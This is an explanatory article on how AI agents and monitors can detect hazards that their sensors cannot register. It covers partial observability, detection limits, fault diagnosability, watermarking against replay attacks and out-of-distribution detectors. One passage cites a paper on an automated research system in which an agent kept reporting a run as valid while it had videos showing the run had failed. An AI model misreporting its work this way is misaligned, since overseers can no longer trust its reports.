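# Training AI agents to notice failures their sensors cannot register

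## How a hazard can escape an agent's sensors

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. Examples include the software that drives a self-driving car and a language model that issues commands to a computer and reads the results. Every agent has a fixed set of inputs, and its surroundings can become dangerous in ways that don't affect any of them. This raises the questions of whether training can teach an agent to notice that it may be missing something, and what the agent should do once it notices. Engineers have approached the problem through fault diagnosis in industry, planning under uncertainty in robotics, and, more recently, the study of how machine-learning systems behave on inputs unlike those they trained on.

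An agent's observation channel is everything it receives from the world, such as camera frames, gauge readings, and the output of software tools. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on those observations. A hazard is a dangerous state of the world, whether or not any sensor responds to it.

The standard mathematical model of this situation distinguishes the state of the world from what the agent observes. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe an agent that takes an action *a*, after which the world moves to a new state *s′*. Instead of *s′* itself, the agent receives an observation *o*, whose probability *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) depends on the action and the new state. Their example is a robot finding its way around an office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and a T-junction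 like an L-junction. A robot that acted only on its latest observation would do the same thing in every place that looks the same, so a good policy also uses memory of earlier observations and actions.

This definition allows different states to produce the same observation. In one small worked example, an agent moves along a row of four squares, three of which look identical. If one of those three held a hazard that changed nothing the agent receives, no policy could react to it. Safety engineers also assume a gap between the world and what a system perceives. The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) describes the scene a vehicle perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth".

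### Four ways to miss a hazard

Sometimes no sensor measures the variable that matters. A household smoke alarm does not respond to carbon monoxide, so a family with a leaking boiler and a perfectly good smoke alarm gets no warning. Learned agents can have the same gap in what they represent. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a driving agent that learned in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, a street with an ambulance and a street without one look the same to it, and it keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator cannot help, however much of it there is, because the agent has no feature by which to tell the two streets apart. (They call such a state, in which the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations behind it, a blind spot.)

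A hazard can also escape sensors that would normally register it because it lies beyond their range or field of view. A driver waiting at a junction with a building on the corner cannot see a car coming down the side street, however good their eyesight. Xu and Sankar (2026) point out in *Evidence of Absence* that cameras and radar have the same weakness, even when they cover the full 360 degrees. Whether a hazard is out of reach depends on the sensor, though. Sound bends around corners, and in Xu and Sankar's recordings at blind junctions, a system with a microphone array gave warning an average of 1.7 seconds before the approaching vehicle came into line of sight.

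A broken sensor is easy to catch when it goes silent, and much harder to catch when it keeps producing believable values. A fuel gauge stuck at half full will pass for a working one for days because half full is a normal reading. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention a temperature module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. A reading of 30 is plausible on both scales, but it means a warm afternoon in Celsius and just below freezing in Fahrenheit, which is an important difference for a vehicle deciding whether the road might be icy.

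Finally, the agent can misread a signal that arrives intact. ISO gives the example of an automatic braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes unnecessarily. The reverse error, mistaking a hazard for something harmless, contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night.

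*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, shows that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. The software labelled her a vehicle. Less than half a second later the lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, registered an unknown object. Over the next few seconds the label changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time it changed, the software dropped the object's tracking history, and without a history it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. The software was also not designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then held back braking for a full second because Uber had worried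 about false alarms. The day after the crash, the city's police chief had instead described a hazard that no sensor could have detected in time, saying that the collision would have been difficult to avoid because of how Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway" (Fortune, 2018).

The system reported no sensor failure during the trip. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than the video suggested. The board gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. That finding concerns who should have prevented the crash and does not change the timeline of the sensor data.

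Misreading differs from the other problems because the information was already in the sensor data. Another program with the same sensors could have done better. Uber's repair is fair evidence of this, since after the crash the company changed its software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its label changes, without adding a sensor. A software change would not help with the car behind the building or the gas that the smoke alarm ignores, because those hazards never affected the signal. From outside, the cases look alike. An onlooker knows that the vehicle did not brake and has a dark video, which makes it plausible that the sensors missed the hazard. A wrong diagnosis can lead to a repair that does little, such as adding a sensor to a system that misinterprets the data it already has, or improving the interpretation of data that contains no trace of the hazard.

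The usual engineering categories can group hazards that are missing from an agent's data with hazards that the agent misreads. ISO separates faults, which an older standard covers, from the limitations of systems in which nothing has broken. A short sensor range and a misclassified object both count as limitations, although only the misclassified object is in the data. The four-step model that Hodge and colleagues use (sense, understand, decide, act) is more helpful because it places misreading in the understanding step and the other failures at the sensing step or before it.

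Some failures can be classed as either unmeasured or misread, depending on where one takes the sensor channel to begin. *Agon* (2026), a paper about an automated research system, describes a trained policy that never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes, although every episode was reported as completing normally. If the supervising agent receives only the completion message, its inputs do not measure contact with the object. If it also receives recordings of the episodes, it has misread them. The paper also describes an agent that failed in this second way, continuing to report a run as valid when it had videos showing something was wrong.

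### A road that is sometimes foggy

A vehicle driving with a camera and a lidar illustrates most of the difficulty. There may be an obstacle on the road, such as a stalled car. A monitor, the part of the system that reads the observations, must decide whether to raise an alarm. An obstacle plainly changes the observations in clear air, but in dense fog they may be almost the same with or without the stalled car.

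*FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, uses three densities of fog, with visibility distances of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Visibility distance is the range at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air. A car at 45 miles per hour covers 50 metres in about two and a half seconds.

Lidar does worse than this suggests because its light crosses the fog twice. The fog multiplies the returning power by exp(−2*αR*), where *R* is the range to the object and *α* measures how strongly the fog weakens light per metre. If the fog weakens the laser light about as much as visible light, an object at the visibility distance sends back 5% of 5%, or one four-hundredth, of the light it would return in clear air. The fog also reflects some of the pulse. Where that reflection is stronger than the object's, the simulation behind *FogDrive* replaces the object with a nearer point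 in the fog. The lidar therefore still returns points in fog, but some of them come from the fog itself.

Part of the loss happens after the light has returned. A lidar's detector receives a continuous curve of light over time, and conventional processing keeps only the peaks. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset of complete lidar curves recorded in fog, found that this step discards most of the returns from objects when the fog is dense. A driving agent that receives only the peaks cannot recover the discarded returns, but the engineer who decides what the lidar passes on can recover at least some of them. Adding radar would change the example more drastically. *FogDrive* does not add fog effects to its radar data, on the ground that simulated effects would introduce an artefact and would not reproduce a real failure. The vehicle in the example therefore has no radar.

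Fog is also a realistic choice. In the tests reported in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), fog density and the height of the sun affected object detection more than other weather factors did. Williams (2025), in *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework*, shows photographs in which a widely used detection program misses vehicles in haze and snow, and notes that a car relying on it alone could misjudge a left turn. Williams traces such failures to the perceiving agent, the environment and the target, usually in combination, as when a camera with limited contrast views a car the colour of the road through mist. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating nine crashes and has asked Tesla how well its driving software detects glare, fog and airborne dust and alerts the driver to them.

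A monitor's true-alarm rate on this road is how often it sounds when there is an obstacle, and its false-alarm rate is how often it sounds when there isn't one. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that always sounds has a perfect true-alarm rate. Xu and Sankar set the false-alarm rate at the highest level a driver will tolerate, because people ignore a warning that fires too often, and then look for the highest true-alarm rate within that limit. Uber's one-second delay on braking was an attempt to manage the same trade-off, and it used up most of the time that was left.

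A monitor may also output probabilities, which are calibrated if they match how often the event occurs. When the vehicle estimates a 10% chance of an obstacle, there should be one 10% of the time. The acoustic warnings of Xu and Sankar had an expected calibration error of 0.034, meaning that predicted risk and observed frequency differed by about three percentage points on average. But if one stretch of road in a hundred has an obstacle, a monitor that outputs 1% everywhere is calibrated and still useless, because it does not help the vehicle identify which stretches have obstacles.

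### What it means to notice

The vehicle in the fog could notice a problem in two ways, which require different evidence. It could infer from some clue that a stalled car is probably there. Or it could recognise that its sensors could not have detected a stalled car, and so withdraw the conclusion that the road is clear. In the second case, it learns nothing about the road itself, only that the lack of a detection is weak evidence that the road is clear.

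Psychologists have studied this second sense in people. Mazor's *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model* begins with a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. Smelling nothing, the shopper concludes that the shop has none, then wonders whether their nose is working and sniffs a mandarin to check. The mandarin smells as it should, so the shopper becomes more confident that there is no durian, even though sniffing the mandarin tested only their nose and gave no information about the shop's stock.

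Mazor borrows a definition from the linguist Benoît de Cornulier: John knows whether something is the case if, first, he would know it if it were so, and second, he knows that this first condition holds. For a vehicle on the road, the first condition is that it would register an obstacle if there were one. This holds in clear air but not in dense fog, so a vehicle that reports a clear road in both is assuming the condition holds without checking. Xu and Sankar include this check in their calculation by using the camera's miss rate, the probability that it fails to show a vehicle in plain view under current conditions. As that rate approaches one, seeing no vehicle on camera stops being evidence that none is there.

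People also find this hard. In the experiments Mazor reviews, participants judged whether a faint target had appeared. They were slower and less confident when they answered no, even when they were right, and they often could not tell a missed target from an absent one. The pattern weakened or reversed when the experimenters made targets hard to see by drawing participants' attention away. One possible explanation is that people can monitor lapses in their own attention but cannot detect a loss of signal earlier in perception. If so, people's ability to know when they would have missed something depends on whether they can observe the cause of the miss.

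That distinction also applies to machines, and fog is one of the easier cases. Fog hides the stalled car, but it also makes the camera image pale and flat, so the vehicle has some sign that it can't see as far. A gauge stuck at a normal value gives no such sign, and neither does an ambulance that the agent has no feature to represent. Either way, the agent needs information that the affected sensor did not supply, either a clue to the hazard or knowledge of when that sensor fails.

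## When the observations are the same with and without the hazard

The observation history is everything the monitor in the foggy vehicle has received so far. If a stalled car leaves this history unchanged, no monitor can react to it. More often, the hazard changes the observations slightly, and some monitors can then do better than chance. A short calculation gives the best performance any monitor can achieve.

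### The limit on every monitor

Imagine a thousand drives towards a stalled car and a thousand along an empty road, all in the same weather. Sensor noise makes every drive slightly different, so each group has its own probability distribution over histories. Let *P*(*h*) be the probability of history *h* when the hazard is present, and *Q*(*h*) its probability when the hazard is absent. A monitor amounts to a set *A* of histories on which it sounds the alarm. Its true-alarm rate is the total of *P* over *A*, and its false-alarm rate is the total of *Q* over *A*, so

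true-alarm rate − false-alarm rate = sum over *h* in *A* of [*P*(*h*) − *Q*(*h*)].

A history in *A* raises this difference if it is more probable with the hazard than without it, and lowers the difference if it is less probable. The best choice of *A* therefore contains exactly the histories that the hazard makes more probable. The difference that this choice achieves is the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*:

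TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ × sum over all *h* of |*P*(*h*) − *Q*(*h*)|.

The sum of absolute differences is halved because it counts the same amount twice. *P* and *Q* each add up to one, so the total by which *P* exceeds *Q* on some histories equals the total by which it falls short on the others. A monitor that alarms at random on some histories gets only a fraction of the difference on each of them, so it cannot do better.

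The distance runs from zero to one. At one, no history can occur both with and without the hazard, so a perfect monitor exists. At zero, the two situations are indistinguishable, meaning they produce the same distribution of observations under the agent's behaviour, so every monitor has equal true-alarm and false-alarm rates. For example, a monitor that catches 90% of stalled cars also sounds the alarm on 90% of empty roads.

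Training cannot change this. It selects the set *A*, and more data or a larger network may improve that choice, but *P* and *Q* depend on the road, the sensors and how the vehicle drives. Perfect labels don't help either, because the histories labelled "stalled car" look just like those labelled "empty road". A monitor can learn from them only how common stalled cars are.

A small distance is much better than none. Suppose that in thinner fog a sensor fires 6% of the time when there is an obstacle and 5% of the time when there isn't. One reading gives a distance of only 0.01. With 100 independent readings, the best monitor alarms if the sensor fires six times or more, which happens on 56% of roads with an obstacle and 38% of roads without one, a difference of 0.18. If both rates were 5%, a million readings would leave the distance at zero. (Independence is a generous assumption, since fog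 that hides a car from one lidar pulse will usually hide it from the next.)

### What silence means in clear air and in fog

A vehicle can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of a hazard after an observation. Suppose one stretch of road in 1,000 has an obstacle. In clear air, the vehicle's obstacle sensor fires 95% of the time if an obstacle is there and 5% of the time if not. In dense fog, it fires 5% of the time whether or not an obstacle is there.

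Consider a million stretches of road, of which 1,000 have an obstacle. In clear air the sensor stays silent at 50 of those 1,000, and at 949,050 of the 999,000 empty stretches. So an obstacle is present on 50 of the 949,100 stretches where the sensor is silent, or about 1 in 19,000. Silence cuts the risk by a factor of about 19. If the sensor fires, the risk rises to about 1 in 54.

In fog, the sensor gives no alarm at 950 of the 1,000 stretches with an obstacle and at 949,050 of the empty ones. The chance of an obstacle when there is no alarm is therefore 950 in 950,000, or 1 in 1,000, the same as before the sensor reading. The chance after an alarm is also 1 in 1,000.

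The sensor's detection power is the ratio of the probability of an alarm when the hazard is present to the probability when it is absent, under current conditions. It is 19 in clear air and 1 in fog. If a vehicle keeps using the clear-air figure in fog and hears no alarm, it will estimate the risk as 1 in 19,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and nothing in the sensor's output will correct the error. The pale camera image can indicate fog, but the vehicle also needs information about how fog affects the sensor.

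The pale image can also be evidence of a stalled car. If cars stall or crash more often in fog, the risk may be 1 in 500 before the obstacle sensor reports anything. Across all weathers, histories with a stalled car then contain fog more often than histories without one, so the total variation distance between their distributions is above zero. But this difference doesn't help the vehicle tell a foggy stretch with a stalled car from a foggy stretch without one.

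### Waiting for a later clue

Some failures don't affect observations at first but do later. A failure is diagnosable if later observations are certain to reveal it within a bounded time. Meera Sampath and colleagues introduced this idea in 1995 for systems that move in steps between distinct states. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, restates it in terms of what an observer can know.

Bollig's lecture notes use four small systems, which are easiest to picture as machines with a green light and a red light. A healthy machine shows green at every step. An error may occur at some step without either light indicating it directly, and the machines differ in what their lights do around that step.

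| What the lights do when the error occurs | When an observer can be certain of the error |
|---|---|
| Both lights are off for that one step, then green returns for good | Immediately |
| Green for that step and one more, then red for good | Within two steps |
| Green for some finite number of steps, then red for good | Eventually, with no limit on the wait |
| Green for good | Never |

The dark step reveals the error only to an observer who counts steps, because a record of just the lights that came on would show green lights with no gap. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015) give a practical example in *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components*. A monitor can calculate a battery's expected charge at any moment from its starting charge and discharge rate, then compare that with the observed charge, but it needs a clock to do so.

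Bollig explains that in an ordinary model with finitely many states, eventual detection always implies detection within some fixed number of steps. The machine with no limit on the wait is an exception because its definition rules out any run in which the red light never follows the error. An engineer who relied on such a rule would be assuming something that no finite record could confirm, and would not know how long to wait.

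Bollig also proves that detection within *D* steps is impossible exactly when the system has two runs with identical observations, one containing an error and the other still free of errors *D* steps after that error. A computer can search a finite model for such a pair in a reasonable time, so engineers can check for one before building the system. If there is no such pair, a monitor exists that catches every error within *D* steps and never gives a false alarm. Diagnosability therefore requires the total variation distance to reach one within *D* steps of the error.

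Bollig shows that, for a single observer, catching every error within *D* steps is equivalent to being able to confirm, on an error-free run, that nothing had gone wrong up to *D* steps ago. So when the two-step machine shows no sign of an error, we know it was healthy two steps earlier, but we can't conclude this about the machine that always shows green.

An observer that has just started watching may lack the earlier outputs it needs to recognise a hazard. *Observability and Diagnosability of Finite State Systems* (De Santis and Di Benedetto, 2016) describes a six-state machine in which an observer can recognise one critical state a step late, from the outputs just before and after it. If the machine starts in that state, there is no earlier output, and the observer cannot tell the state from a harmless one. The paper's definitions therefore allow for a start-up period as well as a detection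 delay. They also allow for an observer being sure that the machine has passed through a critical state without knowing at which step.

Slow communication can also make a failure undiagnosable. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (Wang, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) models an air-heating unit. A sensor detects dust, the fan starts to vibrate without any sensor registering it, and then the fan fails. A high temperature reading follows. If readings arrive up to two steps late, an operator can always identify the failure within three steps. If they arrive up to three steps late, the operator may have only the dust reading by then, and that reading would have looked the same before the fan failed.

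Knowledge of how a system works can sometimes replace an observation. Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, build monitors that combine the readings with a model of the system. Suppose no sensor registers a certain fault, but engineers know that it never occurs within ten seconds after a certain signal. If the signal arrives at 0 and 10 seconds, the monitor can rule out the fault for the first 20 seconds. Besides "satisfied" and "violated", their monitors can return "unknown", or "out of model" when the observations contradict the assumptions. The "out of model" verdict is a useful safeguard, but it can reveal a false assumption only if the readings contradict it. If the fault does occur five seconds after the signal and changes no reading, the monitor will still rule it out.

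### What poor sensors do to performance

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) calculates an upper limit on the average reward a robot can earn with a given set of sensors. No controller can exceed this limit, regardless of how large its neural network is or how it was trained, and the best achievable reward may be lower.

For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, the calculation takes the best reward the robot could earn by choosing its action before looking, and adds an allowance for what the sensor reveals about the state of the world. Total variation is one of several ways to measure this allowance. It gives the average distance between each state's distribution of observations and one common distribution, chosen to make that average as small as possible.

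Suppose half of all stretches have an obstacle, and the robot scores 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing without the obstacle sensor scores 0.5 on average. In clear air the robot can average at most 0.95, which it gets by following the sensor. In fog the sensor doesn't help, so the best average is still 0.5.

In a test problem from Majumdar and colleagues, a robot moves left or right along a row of five squares, trying to reach a goal square without entering one filled with lava. They find that if its sensor names a square at random, no policy can earn a reward above 3.5 over five steps. A robot that ignores the sensor and moves left, right, right will reach the goal from any starting square, and it earns 3.425. A useless sensor therefore does little harm when one plan works in every case. Similarly, a vehicle that slows down whenever there is fog is safer around stalled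 cars even if it never detects one.

Often no single plan works. In another example, a robot must pick a path past six randomly placed obstacles, using a sensor that measures distance along a number of rays. With five rays, no policy can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. This limit was estimated by sampling and holds with 95% confidence. A small neural network that received 50 rays managed about 86%, which no amount of training would let the five-ray robot match. Likewise, a network with a sensor range of 1.5 metres beat the limit for any robot with a range of 0.9 metres.

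These limits are only as accurate as the sensor model used to calculate them. If engineers assume that a sensor misses 5% of obstacles, but it misses 95% in fog, the calculation gives the limit for the assumed sensor, not for the real one in fog. Majumdar and colleagues leave inaccurate sensor models to future work.

### Acting to tell the cases apart

The total variation limit holds for a fixed policy. If the agent behaves differently, the distributions *P* and *Q* change, and the distance between them may grow. For example, a fuel gauge stuck at half looks the same as a working gauge on a half-full tank. A driver who suspects the gauge is stuck can add ten litres of fuel and see whether the needle rises, as it would on a working gauge.

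Adding the fuel is a test action, taken because its result would differ if a hidden failure were present. Bozzano and colleagues give the example of a light bulb, which nobody can tell is burnt out until they try to turn it on. Because few systems allow a monitor that works on every run, they recommend one that raises the alarm as soon as its observations make the fault certain. They have used their tools to produce such a monitor for a satellite.

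In *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) object to designing a system's controller separately from its fault detector, because the controller's choices affect which faults the detector can find. They design the two together.

The choice of action can greatly change how long it takes to detect a fault. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) reports simulations of just one fault under many constant settings of two control inputs, each with 14 possible values. Only the inputs changed between simulations, yet the method detected the fault after a single step under some settings and needed at least 42 steps under others.

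Münster, Brøndt and colleagues (2026), in *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, show how to choose inputs that help detect faults that alter one of a system's constants, such as the stiffness of a spring. In their model, the effect of such a fault on the readings grows with the system's motion and with the inputs. A weakened spring in a machine at rest has no effect on the readings, so a passive monitor could not detect it however long it ran.

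Their detector compares each reading with the prediction of a model of the healthy machine and combines the discrepancies into a score. A fault raises the typical score by an amount that depends on a number *λ*. A larger *λ* makes the score more likely to cross the alarm threshold. *λ* accumulates over time, and in a machine that starts at rest and receives no other input, it is also proportional to the square of the test input.

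The engineer rarely knows which fault to look for, so Münster and colleagues list the candidate faults and pick the inputs that make the smallest *λ* among them as large as possible. This keeps the hardest fault to see from being neglected, but it guarantees nothing about faults missing from the list.

Sometimes no action available to the agent can reveal the hazard. The test button on a household smoke alarm confirms that the battery and siren work, but pressing it repeatedly will not make the alarm respond to carbon monoxide. If the observations have the same distribution with and without the hazard under every policy the agent could follow, the agent has to get the missing information from another instrument or from someone who knows more.

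### Catching replayed readings

One example of a test action comes from industrial control security. In a replay attack, an intruder records a plant's normal sensor readings and plays them back to the operators while sabotaging the plant. Sinopoli's *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* compares this to burglars replaying old security camera footage. Because the recorded readings are real, their statistics are normal.

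A standard detector predicts each reading from the control inputs and earlier readings, and raises an alarm when its prediction errors are too large. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, describe what happens when someone feeds it a recording. In many control systems, the detector's estimate soon settles into line with the replayed data, and its true-alarm rate falls until it equals the false-alarm rate. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) calls the detector "completely useless" in this case. (In some other systems the errors grow without limit and the detector catches any long replay.)

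Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to the control inputs. Live sensor readings then reflect the plant's response to the current signal, while a replayed recording reflects its response to an earlier one and no longer matches the predicted readings.

Suppose a controller keeps a tank's level near a target. At each step, the deviation from the target changes by the controller's adjustment plus a random disturbance with variance 1, and the level sensor adds noise with variance 2. The penalty for each step is the squared deviation plus twice the squared adjustment, and the best controller has an average penalty of 3. The detector squares each prediction error and divides it by its normal variance, which gives a score that averages 1 both in normal operation and under a replay attack.

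Adding a random watermark with variance 1 to every adjustment raises the average score under attack to about 1.53, according to the formulas that Liu and colleagues give. If the detector sounds an alarm whenever 100 consecutive scores total more than 130, it gives a false alarm in about 2.4% of such periods and catches a replay in about 86%. Without the watermark, both rates would be 2.4%. The watermark also raises the average cost of running the tank from 3 to 7.

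A weaker watermark disturbs control less but takes longer to reveal an attack. With a quarter of the variance, the cost rises only to 4, but the average score under attack is only 1.13, and the detector needs about 1,200 steps to do as well as it did with 100. That delay may be acceptable if the tank takes days to overflow. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) shows how to maximize the chance of detection for a given loss of control performance.

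The method works only if the attacker cannot fake the response. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that the original scheme fails against more capable attackers. An intruder who could read the watermark and had a good model of the plant could calculate the readings the operators expect. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that passive detection can also fail against attackers with this kind of knowledge, so they recommend active detection.

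An ordinary stuck gauge is easier to detect with a watermark than an attacker is, because the gauge doesn't imitate the right response. But a watermark tests only the path from the control inputs to the readings. The vehicle in the fog could add small random movements to its steering to confirm that its camera is live and working. This test wouldn't reveal the stalled car, because that car doesn't respond to the steering.

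### Paying to look

Watermarks reduce control performance, and most other tests take time, money or energy. Some researchers have used reinforcement learning to train agents to decide when a measurement is worth taking. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020), the agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to measure the resulting state, at a cost. If it doesn't measure the state, it acts on its own estimate. The reward depends on the true state either way, so an agent that avoids the cost by guessing loses reward when its guesses are bad. *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger and Crowley, 2023) is meant for work such as materials design, medicine and deep-sea exploration, where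 measurements can be expensive. On standard control tasks and the video game Pong, its agent learned a better policy than an earlier method while taking fewer measurements.

These agents learn that their information about the world goes out of date and when it is worth updating, which is valuable. But their training assumes away the hardest part of the problem. In *Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement* (2021), the agent can always accept a penalty to take a measurement that removes all its uncertainty. No such measurement exists for a hazard that no sensor registers. An agent trained this way might even learn to trust its measurements too much, because every one it took in training was complete and correct.

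The obstacle sensor illustrates how much an imperfect measurement can be worth. Suppose a collision is a loss of 10,000 units and stopping to avoid one is a loss of 50. If the risk of collision is 1 in 1,000, driving on without consulting the sensor has an expected loss of 10. In clear air, a vehicle that stops only when the sensor fires has an expected loss of about 3, so the reading is worth up to 7 units. In fog, the risk is the same whether or not the sensor fires, so the reading is worth nothing and a vehicle that spends resources to get it wastes them. An agent can learn this difference only if its training includes fog and penalizes it for the collisions.

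### When the test is dangerous

Some tests would reveal the hazard by causing the accident. Striking a match will show whether a room is full of gas, and driving on at full speed will show whether there is a stalled car in the fog. Either action would produce entirely different observations with and without the hazard (a total variation distance of one), so an agent rewarded only for resolving its uncertainty could learn to choose such actions.

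Detecting a failure too late can be as harmful as not detecting it at all. The heating unit that Wang and colleagues describe is diagnosable, but the high temperature reading reveals the failed fan only when the heating coil is already overheating with no air flowing over it, and the damage may be irreversible. The dust reading is a better warning because, in their model, dust always leads to the fan's failure, so an operator who receives it in time can act before the fan stops.

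Deliberate tests of machinery carry a milder version of this risk. Münster and colleagues cap the size of the test input at every step, and the best input for finding a single known fault can stay at that cap throughout the test. A cap that is safe for a healthy machine may be too high for one with a weakened part, which is the machine the test is meant to find. A watermark also disturbs the system, and the extra variation that does little harm when a tank is about half full could make it overflow when it is nearly full.

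A test is therefore safe only if the agent could accept its consequences whether or not the hazard is present. It must also produce a result while there is still time to respond. The vehicle in the fog can run such a test, provided its sensors still work at short range. It can slow down until its stopping distance is no longer than the range at which those sensors reliably detect a stalled car. As it moves forward, it will then detect any stalled car in time to stop. If the fog is too thick for that at any useful speed, the vehicle has no safe test left and must decide without one whether to stop.

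## Unusual observations as a warning sign

To design the test actions described so far, someone lists the faults a machine might have, then looks for an input that would reveal them. But nobody can list everything that might go wrong on a road. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection doesn't require such a list. It compares what an agent observes now with what it observed in training, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. Engineers can build an OOD detector from a record of normal operation alone, without examples of accidents.

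If the vehicle in the fog trained only in clear weather, its pale, flat camera image is unusual, and an OOD detector could raise an alarm. Such an alarm is useful because learned agents tend to do well in conditions like those they trained in and worse elsewhere. This tendency has many exceptions, though, and they matter a great deal when the sensors don't register the danger.

### Ways to score an observation

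The simplest detectors look at one observation at a time and measure how far it is from the average training observation. Let *x* be the current list of readings and *μ* their average in training. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. The Mahalanobis score is then

score = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

Suppose a car records its speed over the ground and the rotation rate of one wheel, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, the score is about 1. If the speed is one standard deviation above average and the wheel rate is one below, the score is 20. In the second case, each reading is ordinary by itself, but together they suggest a locked wheel.

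Distance from the average can be misleading when the training observations form several clusters, because the average may fall in the empty space between them. A density score works better in this case. It places a small hump of probability on each training observation, adds up the humps, and treats a new observation as unusual if the total at that point is low. The estimate gets worse as the number of readings in each observation grows.

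An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an observation and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. If it was trained only on normal observations, it should rebuild unusual ones badly, so the size of its error can serve as a score of how unusual an observation is. But some autoencoders also rebuild unusual observations well, which gives those observations low scores.

An agent that acts also has a record of what it did and what happened next. Imagine a car on ice that keeps going straight when the driver turns the wheel. Every camera frame shows an ordinary road, and the only unusual thing is which frame followed which steering command. Catching this takes a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) uses several neural networks and draws a number of predictions *ŝ* from each. It then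 scores the next observed state *s′* by its squared distance from the closest prediction:

score = minimum over all *ŝ* of ‖*s′* − *ŝ*‖².

Using the closest prediction avoids an alarm when several outcomes are normal and one of them happens.

Another score measures only how much the networks' predictions disagree, without comparing them to the outcome. Networks trained on different samples of the same experience tend to agree where they had plenty of data and differ where they had little, so disagreement can flag an unfamiliar situation before anything has gone wrong. But if all the networks confidently predict that the car will turn, their disagreement stays low even while the car slides.

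### Comparing detectors

Researchers usually compare these scores by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has 0.5.

The obstacle sensor from the earlier example has an AUROC of 0.95 in clear air and 0.5 in dense fog, where it fires equally often with and without an obstacle. Every detector has an AUROC of 0.5 when the total variation distance is zero, because normal and abnormal cases then produce the same distribution of scores.

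AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks cases. It doesn't depend on where engineers set the alarm threshold, so it doesn't measure how long an alarm takes to sound or how many false alarms the detector raises.

### Nine faults in a simulated lander

The benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) shows how much these differences matter. It tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which an agent tries to land a spacecraft gently. The agent receives eight numbers, which give its position, velocity, tilt and rotation and whether each leg is touching the ground. At every time step, it fires one of three engines or none. The agent had already learned to land well, and its policy stayed fixed throughout.

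The researchers fitted every detector to 30 normal flights. They then introduced nine kinds of anomaly, with 20 flights for each. Flights lasted up to 500 steps and the anomaly began at step 166, which left up to 334 steps to detect it. For each anomaly, the table gives the highest AUROC that any of the eight detectors achieved and how long that detector took to raise an alarm.

| What changes after step 166 | Highest AUROC | Average wait for that detector's alarm, in steps |
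|---|---|---|
| Random noise affects all the readings | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero intermittently | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some readings are shuffled in time, which breaks their correlations | 0.999 | 0 |
| All the readings shift and vary more widely | 0.997 | 0 |
| Observations arrive late, by up to ten steps | 0.697 | 323 |
| The engine control sticks and repeats an old command | 0.919 | 45 |
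| Every movement is larger than it should be | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements become too large gradually, over 200 steps | 0.869 | 326 |
| Movements are too large only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 |

Noise, dropped readings and broken correlations were very easy to detect. The best detector for all three calculates summary statistics, such as averages and ranges, over a moving window of recent readings. Late observations were much harder to detect, because each one is a real observation from a moment earlier and is unusual only in relation to the agent's actions. The change that applied only when the main engine fired was harder still. To catch 95% of the affected steps, PEDM would also have had to flag 88% of normal ones.

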